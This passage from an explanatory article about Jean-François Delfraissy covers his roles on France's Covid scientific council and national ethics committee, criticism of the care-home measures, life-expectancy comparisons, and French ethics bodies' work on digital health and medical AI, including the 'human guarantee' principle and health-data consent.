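His other defence was that neither body took decisions and that each role enriched the other. This answers Thibault Bazin's worry about one person having too much power better than it answers Grelier's objection. An ethics committee is useful in an epidemic partly because it can tell a government that its scientific advisers have overlooked something, which is awkward when the chief adviser is also the committee's president. Delfraissy knew the question was fair and said he had asked it himself. He told deputies that he had not sought the council post and would not leave while several regions were in the red for Covid-19. He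 expected to return fully to the CCNE that summer, but the council lasted until the end of July 2022.

By 2023 the concern had shifted to the committee's reputation. Bazin asked how Delfraissy could embody its independence after working so closely with the executive, and Patrick Hetzel said this closeness had damaged Delfraissy's image and might harm the CCNE. But Philippe Juvin, from the same party, told Delfraissy he had been a backbone for the country. Delfraissy replied that the council's members were unpaid and could choose their own subjects. He did not think his work there had disrupted the committee, and said he would resign at once if he felt his presence was disrupting it.

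### Care homes and consultation

When the council closed in the summer of 2022, Delfraissy expressed regret about the treatment of care homes and the lack of consultation with citizens. Two deputies raised these regrets at the 2023 hearing. One, from the far right, called the handling of care homes calamitous and even inhuman, words that seem to be his own. Bazin quoted Delfraissy as saying that the authorities could have drawn on citizens' views about schools and older people, but that politicians had not wanted to do so nationally.

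The second regret goes back to spring 2020, when Delfraissy proposed a citizens' committee to accompany the end of the first lockdown. The government refused, and in June he told deputies that he had told its members they were wrong.

He had more responsibility for what happened in care homes. In its opinion of 16 March 2020, the council called for "exclusion" measures to keep the virus out of them, and said that compliance must be total. The danger was real, as more than 5,000 of France's 15,000 or so Covid-19 deaths by mid-April had occurred in care homes and similar institutions. But the measures also kept families out, and Bazin spoke of residents who declined after going too long without visits. In the same opinion, the council did warn about the psychological effects of isolation on older people, and suggested using the plan that town halls follow in heatwaves. A specialist in old age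 might have pressed the point harder, but the council had none at the time.

### Did France do better than other countries?

Delfraissy told deputies in 2023 that it was not for him to judge the response, but then defended it. Citing unnamed American, British and WHO studies, he said that the pandemic had reduced life expectancy in France by about three months. He put the reduction at six months in Germany, nine months in Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom, about a year and a half in Eastern Europe, and two and a half years in the United States.

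Published figures support the broad pattern. In the United States, life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, close to what he said. Jonas Schöley and colleagues compared 29 countries in *Life expectancy changes since COVID-19* (2022) and found that Western Europe regained at least part of its losses in 2021, while losses in the United States and Eastern Europe were large and lasting. Life expectancy in France dropped by about half a year in 2020 and then partly recovered, so his figure of three months is reasonable for 2021 but too low for 2020. The gap he gave between France and Germany is small enough that choosing different years could change it.

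The council's role in this is harder to determine. Delfraissy himself attributed the American losses to poor access to care and lower vaccination among Black and Hispanic people. If he is right, the comparison is mostly to the credit of French health insurance and the vaccination campaign, and is little help in judging the council's advice on lockdowns or schools.

Life expectancy is also a poor measure of what he regretted most. It is the average age newborns would reach if that year's death rates applied throughout their lives, so a death at 88 lowers it far less than a death at 40. Thousands of deaths in care homes barely change it, and it doesn't reflect the experience of residents who survived but spent months without seeing their families.

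## How did digital technology and AI enter the committee's work, and what has he said about AI?

Delfraissy put big data on his list of new subjects for the CCNE in 2016. This led to a second ethics committee, the pilot digital ethics committee (CNPEN), which he set up in 2019. In his foreword to the CNPEN's book *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), he writes that soon after he took office, he saw that France needed ethical thinking about digital technology in general, including its use in health. He brought people with digital expertise into the CCNE and added the subject to the 2018 états généraux.

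One of these members was Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist at Inria, the national institute for digital research. In 2010 Inria and the CNRS, the national research centre, each started a study of digital ethics, and Kirchner coordinated Inria's. Both concluded that the field should follow a path like that of the life sciences. In 2012 the two institutions set up a joint commission, the CERNA, within Allistene, the alliance of French public research bodies in computing. Max Dauchet, who chaired it for six years, recalls in the same book that the CERNA modelled its mission on the CCNE's but at first struggled to produce opinions, because the subjects were elusive and had a small audience. He calls Delfraissy's welcome of the CERNA in 2018 decisive.

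### The 2018 report on digital health

In March 2018 Delfraissy asked Kirchner and David Gruson to lead a working group on digital technology and health. Gruson had founded Ethik-IA, which was already proposing rules for AI in medicine. The group had twenty members, three from the CCNE and four from the CERNA. About eight others worked for ministries, which was unusual for the CCNE. The group held some thirty hearings and gave the committee a draft in July, in time for opinion 129. The final text, the CCNE's *Numérique & santé* (2018), came out on 19 November.

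The group mainly complained that French healthcare used too little digital technology. If hospitals cannot share records and researchers cannot access the data, patients get worse care than they could have, and the group called this unethical in itself. It therefore advised parliament to legislate as little as possible. It argued that heavy French rules would slow innovation at home and lead patients and doctors to ask for tools built abroad under weaker safeguards. This argument is weaker against European rules, which can also bind foreign suppliers, and the group did prefer to act at European level.

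The group saw two dangers in what it called algorithmic medicine. Modern AI systems learn patterns from many past cases, and even their designers often cannot explain a particular result. The first danger is that, as such a system proves accurate, patients may find it hard to refuse its recommendations and doctors may find it hard to disagree. The patient still signs the consent form, but in practice the software's recommendation has decided the matter, which the group called the delegation of consent. The second danger is that the software calculates probabilities from data on many people, and an individual patient may differ from them in ways the data do not capture, including in what he or she wants. The group acknowledged that medical guidelines already raised both problems, but software could spread them much further.

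Its answer was a principle of "human guarantee", which it wanted in the next bioethics law. Health professionals would regularly check the software's proposals, picking some at random and targeting others. A patient or doctor with doubts could ask for a second opinion from a human doctor, by telemedicine if necessary. The professional treating the patient would still make the final decision. The random checks are probably the most useful part, because the other safeguards depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a doctor who has seen the software be right hundreds of times may stop checking for errors.

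The group also wanted doctors to tell patients before using an algorithm. The Constitutional Council had recently ruled that the administration must tell people when it bases a decision about them on an algorithm, and the group thought the same should apply in medicine. It considered the existing law on consent sound but wanted better ways to apply it, such as asking for consent in stages and giving more protection to vulnerable people.

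### What the committee took from it

The CCNE had by then adopted opinion 129, its advice on the new bioethics law. The opinion, *Contribution du Comité consultatif national d’éthique à la révision de la loi* (2018), gives digital technology and health its own chapter, alongside older subjects such as procreation and organ donation. In a letter printed with Kirchner and Gruson's report, Delfraissy told them that the committee had adopted most of their recommendations. He singled out the human guarantee and the idea that using too little digital technology could be unethical.

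Delfraissy wrote that the committee had put more stress than the group on the risk to people without access to digital tools, especially those who were already vulnerable, such as older people. This was a useful correction to a report that mostly favoured more technology. A hospital that moves its appointments online may save time for most patients, but some of the others may stop coming altogether. In 2021 Delfraissy told deputies that 20 to 22% of French people did not use digital technology.

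The CCNE rejected the most ambitious proposal from Kirchner and Gruson's group, which would have turned the committee into a general national ethics body that could examine driverless cars or autonomous weapons as well as medicine. The mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani had recommended a separate digital committee in his 2018 report on AI for the government. The group feared that a separate body would lose touch with medical expertise, but the CCNE took a position closer to Villani's and offered to help prepare a specialised committee.

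### The pilot committee and the pandemic

In July 2019, prime minister Édouard Philippe asked Delfraissy to set up that committee. The CNPEN first met in December, with Kirchner as its director. It had thirty members, worked under the CCNE's authority and shared its offices and staff. It also had rather little money, which Delfraissy described to the Assemblée nationale as the French way of doing things.

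Three months later much of French life moved online, and questions that the members had expected to have time to study became urgent. The CNPEN's first bulletin, in April 2020, partly covered digital tracking during the epidemic. A contact-tracing app can warn strangers who sat near an infected person on a train, whom a human investigator would never find. But it works well only if many people install it, and it requires a system that records who has been near whom. France launched a voluntary app, StopCovid, that June.

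By March 2021 Delfraissy counted seven or eight official positions on digital technology and the crisis. In his 2022 foreword he lists some of the problems: how telemedicine affects the relationship between doctor and patient, how to protect privacy when people work and study from home, who controls personal data, and how social networks spread information. He also thinks more people would have died in the pandemic without digital tools. He credits them with making lockdown bearable and helping scientists develop vaccines faster than ever before.

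According to the CNPEN, the pilot committee worked on health and also on automated vehicles, facial recognition, online disinformation and chatbots, including "deadbots" that imitate a person who has died. The CCNE could not easily have taken up most of these subjects itself.

### What changed in the 2021 law

The bioethics law of August 2021 extended the CCNE's remit beyond advances in biology, medicine and health to include the health effects of progress in any other field. This covers an algorithm that reads scans or a chemical that pollutes rivers, but not an algorithm that helps decide who gets a loan, unless somebody can show that it affects health. The case for a separate digital committee therefore remained.

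Under an article of the same law on AI in care, a professional who uses a medical device trained on massive data must make sure that the patient is told about it and, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation of their case. The professionals involved must have access to the patient data used and to the results. The device's designers must make sure that users can understand how it works. Parliament adopted the duty to inform that the 2018 group had proposed but left out the random checks and the right to a second human opinion, so a doctor can comply with the article and still follow the software every time.

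### The joint opinions on diagnosis and health data

The CCNE and the CNPEN returned to this problem in a joint opinion on AI in medical diagnosis, published in January 2023 (CCNE opinion 141 and CNPEN opinion 4). They accepted that such systems could help doctors, but held that no diagnosis should go ahead without human intervention, because every system has a margin of error. They also wanted hospitals using AI to put better care ahead of any gain in organisation or cost. This priority is sensible but hard to enforce, because a hospital that buys software to save radiologists' time can nearly always say that patients will benefit too.

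Their other joint opinion, in May 2023, was on health data platforms, large databases that combine medical records from many sources (CCNE 143 and CNPEN 5). Just before it came out, Delfraissy told the Assemblée nationale that it identified undeniable benefits for research, for managing emergencies and for detecting toxic drugs. For example, if a drug harms one patient in ten thousand, a trial of two thousand will probably miss it, but the records of several million people may show it within months.

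Consent is difficult because people give their data to a doctor to get treatment, and nobody can tell them what researchers will want to study ten years later. The 2018 group had proposed asking patients for broad consent in advance, and explaining how the data would be shared rather than who would use them and for what. In clinical studies, it wanted to let patients withdraw this consent only for legitimate reasons, because a drug would look safer than it was if patients who suffered side effects removed their data. The statistical point is correct, but the rule would limit patients' control over their data when they have most reason to want it. The group also admitted that removing names does not fully protect patients, because someone who combines several databases can often work out who they are.

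### One ethics body or two?

The CNPEN was an experiment, and in March 2021 Delfraissy told deputies that he did not know what should replace it. France could create a "digital CCNE" beside the existing one, with the same administration but a separate identity, or it could reorganise the CCNE into pillars for health, digital technology and perhaps the environment.

He found the pillars attractive but worrying. He asked what would entitle one structure to tell people what they should or should not do in ethics, and he feared creating a kind of "agency of ethics" when the CCNE had to remain independent of governments. The deputy Philippe Vigier warned of the opposite risk, a committee that felt free of any collective responsibility.

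Delfraissy's fear has some basis, even though such a body would only advise. Its president, chosen largely by the Élysée, would help set the agenda for medicine, technology and the environment, and there would be no second committee to disagree publicly. Vigier's objection is easier to address because two committees can write joint opinions, as these two did in 2023.

That May, Delfraissy gave deputies a more practical reason for the outcome. The pillars would have required a new law, which seemed too cumbersome, so the government had decided to begin with a separate committee alongside the CCNE. Macron had announced the committee at the CCNE's fortieth anniversary a few weeks earlier. Delfraissy expected it to start within months, called it the first of its kind in Europe and gave it as one of his reasons for wanting another term.

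The permanent committee, the CCNEN, took more than two years to set up. The government created it in 2024. The CCNE announced Kirchner's appointment as its president on 26 February 2025, according to a list kept by AJSPI, the French association of science journalists, and the members followed that September. In the interim, the pilot committee issued an opinion on generative AI in the summer of 2023. Kirchner has had a leading part in French digital ethics for fifteen years, from Inria's study to the CCNEN. That gives the work continuity but leaves a new field dependent on a small circle of people, which Delfraissy complained about at the CCNE when he arrived.

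### AI in the 2026 états généraux

In 2018 participants found data and AI technical and discussed them less than other subjects. They mostly feared that machines would dehumanise care, and that the authorities would offer telemedicine as the only remedy for a shortage of doctors. By 2026 AI in health was one of ten themes, and Delfraissy told deputies that it had attracted great interest.

The CCNE's *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026), a press kit dated 7 July, reports that participants were broadly favourable to AI in health, especially for diagnosis and supporting medical decisions, provided humans kept control and machines did not replace professionals. They worried about hacking, the commercial use of their data and dependence on private technology companies. They also feared that AI would widen inequalities between regions and between people who are at ease with digital tools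 and those who are not.

Much of this repeats 2018. The main additions are chatbots and generative AI, which participants thought were already changing how patients deal with medicine and how professionals work. The 2018 working group had judged the law on consent adequate, but participants in 2026 thought that the complexity and opacity of AI systems weakened consent, and that it needed rethinking so that it did not become a formality.

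The CCNE warns that participants do not represent the population. The 30 citizens it chose by lot worked on freely available genetic tests and "juste soin", or appropriate care, not on AI, so no one yet knows what a varied group of French people would conclude about medical AI after several weekends of hearings. The committee planned its own opinion for the autumn, and Delfraissy told deputies to expect it in November.

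### What Delfraissy himself thinks

Delfraissy explained his views on AI most fully at the May 2023 hearing. He told the Assemblée nationale that health was undergoing a real revolution, with very large databases and algorithms that produce diagnoses, and that this would change both medical jobs and our idea of health. He called his position nuanced and said society urgently needed to debate the matter. He said AI also raised major questions outside medicine, but he left those to the future digital committee.

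His most original remark was that people used to think of the body as organs, then also as a genome, and that data were now becoming part of it too, though the CCNE had made a similar observation in its summary of the 2018 états généraux. French law does not let people sell their organs, so if medical data are part of the body in the same sense, a trade in them becomes harder to justify. If they are only information about the body, ordinary privacy rules may be enough. Delfraissy did not say how far he would take the comparison.

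He gave Denmark as an example of where he might stop. He said it stores cells from the umbilical cord blood of every newborn in a large bank, and he was not sure that France should do the same. Denmark's best-known collection consists of dried blood from a prick in the baby's heel, but his hesitation applies to either. A newborn cannot consent, and the sample may reveal things that the adult would have preferred not to know.

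He expected AI to affect jobs unevenly. He said hospitals will always need nurses to find a vein and care assistants to wash patients or talk with them for a few minutes, but some other professions will change profoundly. He cited an article in the previous day's *Le Monde* about software that helped manage transplant patients' anti-rejection drugs and had corrected 40% of the errors made by specialists. A hospital would also need to know how many new errors the software introduced.

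Three years later, on 24 June, he told deputies that one could fairly ask whether medical studies should remain so long, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 93* (2026). He said that because doctors will rely on new AI tools, their initial training could be shorter and they could specialise further later on. Deputies had also asked him who would control health data and how to prevent algorithms from discriminating, but his reply on AI dealt only with training and doctors' time.

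Shorter training is hard to reconcile with the human guarantee. Doctors can overrule a system only if they know enough to see that it is wrong, and much of that knowledge comes from years of making diagnoses without help. Delfraissy could answer that students spend a lot of time memorising facts that software now supplies, and that schools could use some of that time to teach them how these systems fail. This may be right, but it supports changing the training more than shortening it. Nobody will know whether doctors trained this way are good at catching errors until some of them have practised for several years.

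He also believes that doctors will regain time to listen to patients if they use digital tools well. Software that writes up consultations or sorts scans can save time, but a hospital short of money may use that time to see more patients. In 2023 Delfraissy defended a CCNE opinion on the health system which held that the time carers spend with patients should count for as much as technical procedures. Unless France changes how it pays for care along those lines, the time saved could easily be spent on something other than listening.
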